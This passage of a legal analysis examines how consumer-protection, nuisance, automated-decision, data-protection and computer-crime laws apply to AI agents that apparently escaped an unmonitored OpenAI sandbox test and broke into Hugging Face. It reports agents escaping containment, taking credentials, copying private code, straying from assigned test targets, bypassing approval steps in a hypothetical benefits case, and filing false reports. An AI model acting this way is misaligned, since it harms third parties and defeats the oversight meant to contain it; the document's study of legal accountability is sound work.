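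A practice can violate the unfair branch without breaking any other law, which leaves the meaning of "unfair" vague. California's appeal courts have used at least three tests in consumer cases. Under one, courts weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness. Under another, they ask whether the practice offends a public policy set out in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision. The third copies the federal unfairness test in Section 5. The California Supreme Court acknowledged this disagreement in 2020, in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court*, but did not resolve it.

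The choice of test could decide the unfairness claim against OpenAI. Under the balancing test, the state can accept that testing dangerous models is useful in general but argue that there is no use in testing them with the monitors off. The state also looks able to meet the public-policy test, because breaking into computers is a crime. But if the judge adopts the federal test, the state will again have to find consumers who suffered a substantial injury, which is difficult.

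A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. This is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud, where a victim must have believed a lie and lost something by acting on it. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone bought a ChatGPT subscription because of OpenAI's safety pages. The law lets public prosecutors stop deception before anyone loses money, so the question is how a reasonable reader would understand a company's statement.

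In a California case about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, the state said that Johnson & Johnson's marketing had played down serious complications. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million without requiring proof that particular doctors or patients had relied on the marketing. But the state had the brochures and sales materials, and could compare each with what the company knew at the time. Bonta will need similarly specific statements from OpenAI, because a court can dismiss general talk about safety as puffery.

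Under *Nationwide Biweekly*, California's constitution gives a defendant no right to a jury when the government brings a UCL case for penalties and an injunction. A judge would therefore decide whether OpenAI's tests were unfair. The eight states that sued in October may get local juries, which would probably react more strongly than a judge to the phrase "cyberhacking agents".

### What makes a nuisance public

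The nuisance claim doesn't require a business to have done anything unfair or dishonest. Public nuisance began in medieval England as a remedy against people who blocked the king's highway. It later covered foul smells, polluted rivers and other harm to things everyone used. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property by injuring health, offending the senses or obstructing the free use of property. A nuisance is public when it affects an entire community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

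Under *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang that had taken over a San José neighbourhood, the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. A court decides whether it is unreasonable by comparing the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the conduct. The remedy is abatement, which means ending the nuisance, and the defendant may have to pay for the work.

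According to Boone, California argues that OpenAI's conduct endangers critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This is a traditional nuisance argument, under which the owner of a factory that poisons a river can't make the people downstream pay for filters.

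The July attack, however, may not have interfered with a right that everyone shares. The agents broke into one company, and Hugging Face's right to keep intruders off its servers is a private one, like a homeowner's right to keep out burglars. The RubyGems allegations fit the definition better because anyone can use that library, and closing registration affects people who have no connection with OpenAI. The state can also argue that the incidents, taken together, show that agents which might attack any connected machine threaten the internet as a common resource. It says that any product or service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in the next incident, which is a broad claim to base on a small number of proven intrusions.

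### Lead paint and opioids

California's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). Ten cities and counties had sued paint companies over lead paint in old houses, where flakes and dust were still poisoning children decades after the paint was applied. The companies had sold a legal product, and no one could tell which firm had made the paint in any given house. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children.

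After a trial without a jury, the judge ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the hazard. The appeal court largely agreed. It accepted that the community had a shared right to housing that does not poison children, and compared housing to water and electricity as a resource on which everyone depends. But it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, so it limited the fund to houses built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, 19 years after the litigation began.

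Oklahoma tried a similar theory against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. In 2019 a trial judge found that the company had misled doctors about the risk of addiction and had caused a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay $465 million towards one year of treatment and prevention. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021 by five votes to one.

The court gave three main reasons in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*. Selling a lawful product seldom violates a right that the public holds in common, rather than harming many individuals. The company no longer controlled the pills after it had sold them, so it could not end the nuisance. And if nuisance law covered products, a manufacturer could remain liable indefinitely after a sale. The justices added that choosing a policy for the opioid crisis was the legislature's job.

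A San Francisco judge does not have to follow an Oklahoma decision, and *ConAgra* remains good law in California. Even so, in November 2021 an Orange County judge rejected local governments' public-nuisance claims against Johnson & Johnson and three other drug companies in opioid litigation, because the governments had not shown how many harmful prescriptions resulted from misleading marketing rather than from proper medical decisions.

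OpenAI is in a weaker position than the drug companies on control and causation. It never sold the research model, and it ran the agents on its own systems until they escaped. No doctor, patient or later owner stood between the test and the damage. An escape is therefore more like factory smoke than a defective product, and the Oklahoma court's worry about endless liability for old sales hardly applies. That reasoning is a bigger obstacle to the nuisance claim that PPC Land lists in Florida's earlier lawsuit over ChatGPT, because that claim concerns a product that millions of people have chosen to use.

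OpenAI has a better argument on abatement. Lead paint stays on the wall until someone removes it, so the judge in *ConAgra* could identify what the abatement money would fix. The agents left Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company has fixed the vulnerabilities. The remaining risk is that another test will go wrong. Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they want convincing evidence that harm is coming and are reluctant to act on a remote possibility. The record of 2026 makes further small intrusions easy to predict, but it offers much less support for an order based on the risk of an attack on a power grid, where the damage would be far greater and nobody can calculate the odds.

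A sensible abatement order would probably focus on the tests, and California would not need to prove that AI might destroy civilisation to get one. A judge could require OpenAI to keep its monitors running, disconnect test systems from the internet, and bring in an outside inspector.

### The attempt to stop development altogether

The nonprofits do rely on the possibility of destruction. They are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and they are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any new AI models. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose programs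 director had suggested a false-advertising case in August.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face attack, then describes several smaller episodes in which agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gave Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The groups argue that the companies do not understand their own systems, have no reliable way to control them and are about to build systems that improve themselves without human help.

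Most of the evidence about catastrophe comes from the defendants. The groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They also cite a filing made with financial regulators two days before the lawsuit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

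These admissions are useful because a company can't easily dismiss its own warnings as alarmism. But the companies were describing what might happen, often years ago and with no particular model in mind. A judge would still have to decide whether each company's current conduct is unlawful. The incidents described at the start of the complaint involve OpenAI and Anthropic, so an order against Google or SpaceX would need separate evidence about that company.

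Swenson reports that the groups base their UCL claim on danger to public health and interference with property such as computer systems. The Civil Code defines a nuisance in similar terms, so the groups seem to be using the UCL's unlawful branch to borrow nuisance law. This could be a clever way around the rule that a private party can sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury of its own. However, the UCL has a different standing requirement, which may prove almost as hard to meet.

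### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. Some lawyers exploited this by suing large numbers of small businesses, such as car repair shops, over trivial violations and then offering to settle. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an actual injury and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition. The attorney general is exempt from this requirement, which is one reason the state has a much easier case than the nonprofits.

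The four groups say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources from other planned work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), where a doctors' association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy on patient referrals. The court held that such costs can count as lost money or property if the organisation incurs them to protect an existing mission from the practice it is challenging. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

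The companies are likely to argue that a group founded to campaign about AI was doing its normal job. Public Citizen and Heat Initiative may have a stronger case if they can show that they dropped work on other subjects. The companies can also cite *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court said that an organisation can't gain the right to sue by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. Federal rules on standing do not bind a California court, but Proposition 64 referred expressly to the federal standard, so the companies have grounds to ask for a narrower reading of *Aetna*. They will also argue that the groups chose to spend the money and that no particular company's tests caused them to do so.

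Hugging Face could easily show that it lost money, because it paid for the investigation and repairs. It could probably also claim a special injury under nuisance law. It is the company best placed to sue under the UCL, but it has little financial reason to do so. Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can get an injunction and the return of money or property that the defendant took from them, but not damages, and OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on forensic specialists.

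### Whether a judge should decide

Even if the nonprofits are allowed to sue, the companies can argue that a trial court is the wrong place to decide whether the world should have more powerful AI. California judges sometimes decline to hear UCL claims that would require them to settle complex economic policy or do an agency's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused to supervise nurse staffing in a chain of care homes because the state health department already did so. Deciding when five companies may resume training their models would require far more technical supervision than monitoring nurse staffing.

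The companies can also argue that the legislature expected them to keep developing models when it passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. Under *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), a court may not use the UCL to forbid conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court in that case distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to ban it, and SB 53 doesn't permit anyone to run a test that breaks into other people's computers.

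For this reason the objection is much stronger against the nonprofits than against Bonta. Judges have long ordered businesses to stop harming their neighbours, and no California agency sets containment standards for AI tests that a court could defer to. A ban on new models would involve national security, foreign competition and the loss of whatever good the models might do. The nonprofits' best answer is that Congress has not acted and that waiting for it could be fatal. That may be a good reason for legislators to hurry, but the nonprofits would still have to show a judge which existing law makes all frontier development illegal.

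California courts have been willing to use the UCL against an entire business model when the underlying violation was clear. In May 2020 the state and three cities sued Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as independent contractors, contrary to a recent labour statute. In August a San Francisco judge ordered the companies to stop, and an appeal court upheld the order in October. The order never took effect, because the appeal court had put it on hold during the appeal and in November, after a campaign funded mainly by the companies, voters exempted them from the statute.

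## Automated-decision and data-protection statutes

Automated-decision statutes govern the software that banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use to make or shape significant decisions about individuals. A lender that scores applicants with such software may have to tell them about it, explain a refusal, let them opt out or appeal to a human, and assess the risks before using it. Most of these laws grew out of data-protection law, which controls how organisations collect, use and secure information about people. Unlike the claims in the California lawsuits, both kinds of law set out detailed duties that apply before anyone is harmed.

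Legislators did not write automated-decision and data-protection statutes with containment failures in mind. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, treats the two technologies as separate problems. It describes automated decision systems as fairly simple tools that make predictions for a narrow purpose, and it focuses mainly on bias and error. In one of its examples, a model trained on the records of 15,000 pneumonia patients recommended treating those with asthma as outpatients because they seldom died. Their death rate was low because hospitals had always given them extra care.

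For automated-decision tools, the committee discussed notice, opt-outs, appeals and outside audits. Its chapter on frontier models, which covers cyberattacks and loss of control, instead discusses incident reporting, whistleblower protection and adversarial testing. In May 2025 the committee called the frontier risks "speculative and remote", but the events of 2026 have made that judgment out of date. The division between automated-decision tools and frontier models is also harder to maintain now that an agent built on a frontier model can process benefit claims.

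### What triggers each law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, is the oldest of the three main provisions and has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and these require safeguards such as human review.

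The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A German credit agency calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A company that supplies the output can therefore owe the duties that apply to automated decisions, even if another company rejects the applicant.

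California's automated-decision rules, issued under the state's consumer privacy act, cover "significant decisions", meaning those that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. They apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* compares this exception to the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions.

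The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. They will then have to give notice before using the technology, explain how it reached a result, and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions. They must also assess the risks before they start using it. One commenter feared that companies would avoid these requirements by calling their software AI. The CPPA replied that the rules also apply to AI when a business uses it to make a significant decision.

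Colorado's legislature passed the first version of its AI law in 2024, and the start date later slipped from February to 30 June 2026. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

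The law firm Davis Polk notes that the replacement dropped the 2024 law's duty of reasonable care, mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programmes. That duty of care concerned discrimination, so even the 2024 law would not have specified how developers should build sandboxes to contain AI systems.

The new test in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. This is broader than the California test because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. Colorado also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits, which California leaves out.

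How much influence counts as material is still unsettled. In August the state's Department of Law proposed two standards and asked the public to choose between them, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding.

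### An agent breaks into a server

Article 22 does not apply to an agent that leaves a test environment, breaks into another company's server and copies some software. The agent makes decisions, such as which machine to attack, but none of them determines whether a particular person gets a job, a loan or medical care. The California and Colorado laws don't apply for the same reason.

Colorado's definition of "developer" is another barrier. It excludes anyone who develops and uses a system solely for research, as long as the research involves no consequential decision, and anyone who uses a system internally without offering it to others for such decisions. The research model that caused most of the damage in July fits both descriptions.

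Automated-decision statutes might not apply to an attack even if it harmed many people. If the attack shut down a hospital's booking system, patients would lose their appointments, as they would if software had rejected them, but nobody would have made a decision about any of them. A letter explaining the role of automated technology would also be ill-suited to an outage.

### An agent changes who gets treatment or money

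Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to clear a backlog of claims and requires a caseworker to approve every change. The agent bypasses the approval step and stops payments to 300 people. This is a containment failure too, but here it affects identifiable individuals.

Under the GDPR, the office's plan for human approval would not help it much, since no human took part in the decisions. European regulators' guidance gives the denial of a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The office is the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed, so it would owe the duty. It might argue that it never made these decisions because the agent disobeyed. That argument seems weak if the office gave the agent access to the records and then withheld the money in its own name.

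Colorado's statute would place most of the duties on the deployer, meaning the organisation using the system. The deployer must give notice before using the system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe the decision and the system's part in it. People can then ask for correction of inaccurate data and for human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The statute covers an "action" about a consumer as well as a decision, so changing someone's payment record could qualify.

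One difficulty is that the 30 days run from the decision, and an office that doesn't know its agent has stopped the payments can't explain why they stopped. Another is that a deployer must be a "person doing business in Colorado". A state agency might argue that it isn't one, but a private contractor running the system would find that much harder to argue.

Under Colorado's statute, a developer that marketed the agent for benefits work must give the deployer documentation on the system's known risks and limitations. If the developer had seen the agent evade approval steps in testing, it would have to disclose that. This duty is probably the closest the statute comes to a rule on containment. A developer selling a general-purpose model for other uses has no such duty, and the statute does not cover chatbots if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using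 them that way.

Exemptions remove much of healthcare from the two American laws, although both list it as a covered area. California's privacy act doesn't cover nonprofits or public agencies, and it exempts patient information that health-privacy laws already govern. Colorado exempts healthcare providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, for most purposes other than employment. They must still give patients a general notice that they use automated-decision technology and explain its role in decisions about discounted care. A hospital in Colorado would therefore have to explain an AI agent's role in denying a patient help with a bill, but the law would require very little if the agent moved the same patient down the list for surgery.

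The GDPR has no such exemption for hospitals. An agent that cancelled treatment without human involvement would probably violate Article 22, and the patient could demand compensation for any resulting harm. Regulators can fine the hospital up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although EU countries may limit fines on public bodies. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's statute, and must usually first allow 60 days to correct a violation if it can be corrected. The attorney general can skip that step for knowing or repeated violations.

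All this assumes that the hospital or benefits office chose to use the agent. If the agent had escaped from another company's test and altered the same records, the office would not have deployed it. A lawyer could argue that the developer had lost Colorado's research exclusion because its system had affected a consequential decision. But the developer's duty is to send documentation to its customers, and here it has none. The GDPR has a similar gap because the developer did not determine why or how the office's data would be processed. People who lost payments could still ask the office to correct its records, but that would not prevent another escape.

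### When the agent reaches personal data

Data-security duties apply whether or not a system makes a decision about anyone. Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. In California, businesses whose data processing poses a significant risk to consumers' security must carry out an annual cybersecurity audit, and an executive must attest in writing that it took place (FPF, *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief*, 2025). The largest businesses' first audit reports are due in April 2028.

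These duties were designed to keep intruders away from the information an organisation holds, not to protect outsiders from the organisation's own software. As under the *Wyndham* precedent, a regulator would start with Hugging Face's security, and OpenAI's containment would matter mainly if its agents had endangered data that OpenAI itself held. They may have done so, since agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, but Hugging Face's complaint would be a different one.

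California lets consumers sue after some data thefts without proving a financial loss. They can claim between $107 and $799 each per incident if a business failed to take reasonable precautions and someone stole certain kinds of unencrypted personal information. The defendant is the business that held the data, so Hugging Face's users would sue the company the agents attacked.

Under the GDPR, a controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. California gives businesses 30 days to notify residents, but only if an unauthorised person has acquired certain kinds of unencrypted information,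 such as medical details or a name with a social security number. A business that has to notify more than 500 residents must also inform the attorney general.

The agents opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face, and whether this required notice depends on what the datasets contained. Neither law would require notice for a set of test questions with no names. If a customer had uploaded personal data, Hugging Face would probably count as a "processor", a company handling data on someone else's behalf, and would have to inform the customer, who would then decide whether to notify the regulator. In Europe, opening a file can be enough for a breach, while in California it would also matter whether the agents had acquired the contents.

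The European definition of a breach also includes unauthorised changes to data. An agent that altered hospital records without copying anything could therefore trigger a report to the regulator within three days, whether or not Article 22 applied. California's definition requires that data be acquired, so the same event might never be reported to the state attorney general as a data breach.

Neither law requires the developer to warn an organisation that its agent has broken into. The deadlines start when the organisation holding the data discovers the breach or hears about it from someone else. OpenAI took weeks to notify Medicare of the suspected Australian breach, and such a law would not have required it to do so sooner. This is a serious weakness when the developer has the agent's logs and the victim may not know about the breach.

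A developer could acquire duties of its own if its agents brought back personal data. Storing the files, even for an investigation, counts as processing, so the developer would need a lawful basis for keeping them and would have to secure them. That would give a European regulator a reason to ask what the agents took, though not a general power to inspect the sandbox.

### Whether to stretch these laws

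The best argument for extending data-protection law to containment failures is that its regulators can act quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing a recent leak of users' information and several other concerns. It did not have to wait for a trial. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. Few other authorities have taken a leading AI product offline.

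A regulator could try to use the GDPR to intervene in a developer's internal test. Developers train frontier models on text that includes personal information, and in December 2024 the EU's data-protection authorities said that such models are not necessarily anonymous. Running one could therefore count as processing personal data, even if the test data includes none. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, so the regulator could demand an assessment covering the risk of the model escaping, and order the developer to stop the test if the developer refused.

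This reasoning works fairly well for the benefits office. Before giving an agent control over people's income, an organisation should consider what happens if the agent exceeds its permissions, and a regulator can require that without stretching the law. The reasoning works badly for the July test, because the regulator would be stopping the test for a reason that had little to do with the danger. The training data would contain personal information whether or not the sandbox was secure, and a developer could resolve a complaint about that information without changing the sandbox.

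Redefining "decision" to include everything an agent does would cause a different problem, because notices and appeals would be useless for the thousands of actions that made up the July attack. They make sense when someone has lost a benefit and wants it back.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument for regulating AI by its use when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. In his veto message, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reproduced, he objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those criteria work well for an agent in a hospital, but they would have given a regulator little reason to examine OpenAI's July test, which was supposed to run in a closed environment, make no decisions about people and use no patient records.

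## Computer-crime law when no person intended the intrusion

Hacking laws fit what the agents did at Hugging Face far better than laws on consumer protection or automated decisions. The agents took credentials, entered another company's servers without permission and copied private code. If an OpenAI employee had done this deliberately, a prosecutor would have had a fairly easy case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute, passed in 1986. But the CFAA mostly punishes people who meant to get in, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

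### What the CFAA forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects almost any computer connected to the internet, including some outside the United States. Four of its offences could matter after a containment failure.

| Offence | Intent to get in | State of mind about damage | Longest sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access that obtains information, (a)(2) | Required | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
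| Sending code or commands that cause damage, (a)(5)(A) | Not required, but the sender must act knowingly | Intentional | Usually 10 years, more for injury or death |
| Unauthorised access that recklessly causes damage, (a)(5)(B) | Required | Reckless | 5 years |
| Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Required | None | 1 year |

A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. "Damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a file is not damage on its own. The five- and ten-year sentences for damage also require a listed harm, such as a physical injury, damage to ten or more computers, or losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

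Three of the four offences require intentional access, however careless the defendant was about damage. The other one requires intentional damage.

### Why an undirected break-in is hard to fit

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit has held that an AI agent isn't a "whoever". Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. The court overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes the judges' description of the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

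The court then identified the customer as the person using the tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that customers were reaching Amazon through their own computers, so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's servers.

That reasoning doesn't protect OpenAI much, because no customer asked for the July attack and OpenAI was running the agents itself. The judges also left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining entry, and a prosecutor could reasonably argue that OpenAI did.

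Intent is the bigger problem. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test inside a sandbox, and the agents later attacked Hugging Face without anyone's approval. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offence, and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to break into anything.

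The CFAA requires that the same defendant both gained access and intended to. The company may have gained access without intending to, while the AI system pursued it deliberately but can't commit a crime.

### The Morris worm

Schneier compared the July breach to the Morris worm and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Robert Morris was a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 1991 even though he had not meant to do any damage.

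The comparison with *Morris* is weaker than it looks because Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself. The court held that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. OpenAI did ask its agents to exploit software flaws, but only on targets inside the test. *Morris* would be a much better precedent against a developer that deliberately sent an agent onto the internet to break into computer systems and was then surprised by the results.

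### Knowledge and recklessness

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecution for recklessly causing damage is at least plausible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, disable its safeguards and leave it with restricted internet access.

There is good evidence of recklessness. OpenAI said that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The company had also seen agents break the rules in May and June. The paper introducing ExploitGym, co-written by OpenAI researchers, had already shown that agents stray from their assigned targets. Seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the tokens that prove a successful attack, but only 120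 counted because it had captured the other 90 through a different flaw from the one assigned. This gave OpenAI some warning, though attacking the wrong flaw inside a test is very different from attacking another company.

However, recklessness about damage can't replace intent to gain access. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and accidentally deletes patient records commits the reckless-damage offence. If a developer's agent does the same thing but the developer never meant it to enter the network, the developer doesn't commit that offence, no matter how badly the developer built the sandbox.

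Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let drivers pursue a CFAA claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged their cars' systems. Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars, so the case supports claims over unintended damage but offers little support for claims over unintended access.

Evidence of knowledge could help a prosecutor more, because criminal law often treats people as intending a result they know is practically certain to follow from their actions. If a developer saw its agents break out of the same sandbox ten times, changed nothing and ran the test again, a jury might well find that it intended the eleventh escape. The case would be stronger still if staff watched an agent enter someone else's server and let it continue. OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the Hugging Face break-in only after the break-in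 had ended, so a prosecutor would look closely at what on-call staff had understood from the alert of 27 June. The prosecutor would have to show that staff knew more than that an agent had broken a test's rules. Proof that they knew it was inside another organisation's computer might be enough.

### Wilful blindness

A defendant who deliberately avoids learning the facts may still be liable. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, suggests using the Supreme Court's test from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. Under that test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. The court said wilful blindness requires more than recklessness.

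OpenAI did not run its monitors on the July test. An employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. If that is right, perhaps nobody decided to leave this particular test unmonitored. If an email had told staff to leave the monitors off so that there would be no record of escapes, that would be strong evidence of deliberate avoidance.

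Even then, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, but the access offences require intent. A court would also have to treat what the company refused to learn as something it intended.

### The company's tool and the company's mind

Ahmed Ghappour, a computer-law scholar at New York Law School, says that the models "are the company's tool" (Sumsub, 2026). This makes it easy to prosecute someone who orders an agent to hack. Federal law has long punished people who wilfully cause others to commit a crime, even if the person carrying it out is innocent, and an agent could take that person's place. But calling the agent a tool doesn't establish that its owner intended the intrusion. Ghappour thinks that negligence and product liability raise the more interesting questions when nobody has directed the agent.

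In law, a corporation's intent comes from its employees. Under a 1909 Supreme Court decision, a company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. Having told employees not to break the law is not always a defence. If OpenAI had given the same test to 700 human employees and they had broken into Hugging Face to get better scores, the company could have been criminally liable.

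No court has extended the rule for employees to AI agents. Some courts have combined what different employees knew to establish what a company knew, but they have been reluctant to find criminal intent this way when no single employee had it. Raj expects that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

Treating an agent's recorded reasoning as the company's state of mind would also give developers a reason to train models to stop writing down their doubts, and those records are among the best evidence investigators have. Under that approach, the agent that called the July intrusion "arguably unauthorized" would have supplied evidence against OpenAI. According to Techdirt, Anthropic had told some of its agents that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have had an innocent state of mind despite doing much the same thing.

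### What the victim could claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation and an injunction. Hugging Face could probably show the required $5,000 of loss from its investigation and repairs alone, because the statute counts the cost of responding to an attack. It would have two years to sue and would need to meet the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one.

But it would still have to prove that OpenAI violated the CFAA, including the required intent. The statute also bars claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which OpenAI would surely cite against a lawsuit over a sandbox that failed to contain a model. California's hacking statute is somewhat broader, since it covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed and has no $5,000 threshold for civil claims, but the defendant must still act knowingly.

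Trespass to chattels is an older civil claim for interfering with someone else's movable property, and courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. A defendant can be liable without knowing that the interference is wrongful, for example by taking your laptop in the belief that it is theirs. But they must have meant to touch the laptop or known that contact was substantially certain. OpenAI could argue that it never meant to touch Hugging Face's servers.

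The claim also requires some harm to the property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the messages neither damaged its computers nor stopped them from working properly. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, so it has a better case on this point than Intel did.

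Making the claim easier to win could give server operators too much control. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that operators need a legal right to keep out hostile attacks but will claim more control than they should. A rule that covered every unwanted visit by an agent could also make people liable when their shopping software visits a site whose operator doesn't want it there.

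### The UK Computer Misuse Act

British prosecutors would have a similar problem. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intent to secure unauthorised access, which seems to have been missing in the July intrusion. The firm suggests that the law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do real damage.

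Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to covering an intrusion that no person intended. It applies to anyone who does an unauthorised act that impairs a computer, or causes one to be done, and recklessness about the impairment is enough. The maximum sentence is ten years, and a related offence carries up to life in prison for the most serious harm. Unlike the American reckless-damage offence, section 3 does not require the defendant to have intended access. But the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, and a company that believes its agents are still in their sandbox lacks that knowledge.

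### What prosecutors have done

Hugging Face made its report to the local police, according to Booth. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bureau had announced no investigation by late September. In mid-October, Mills (2026) reported in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that nobody had filed criminal charges.

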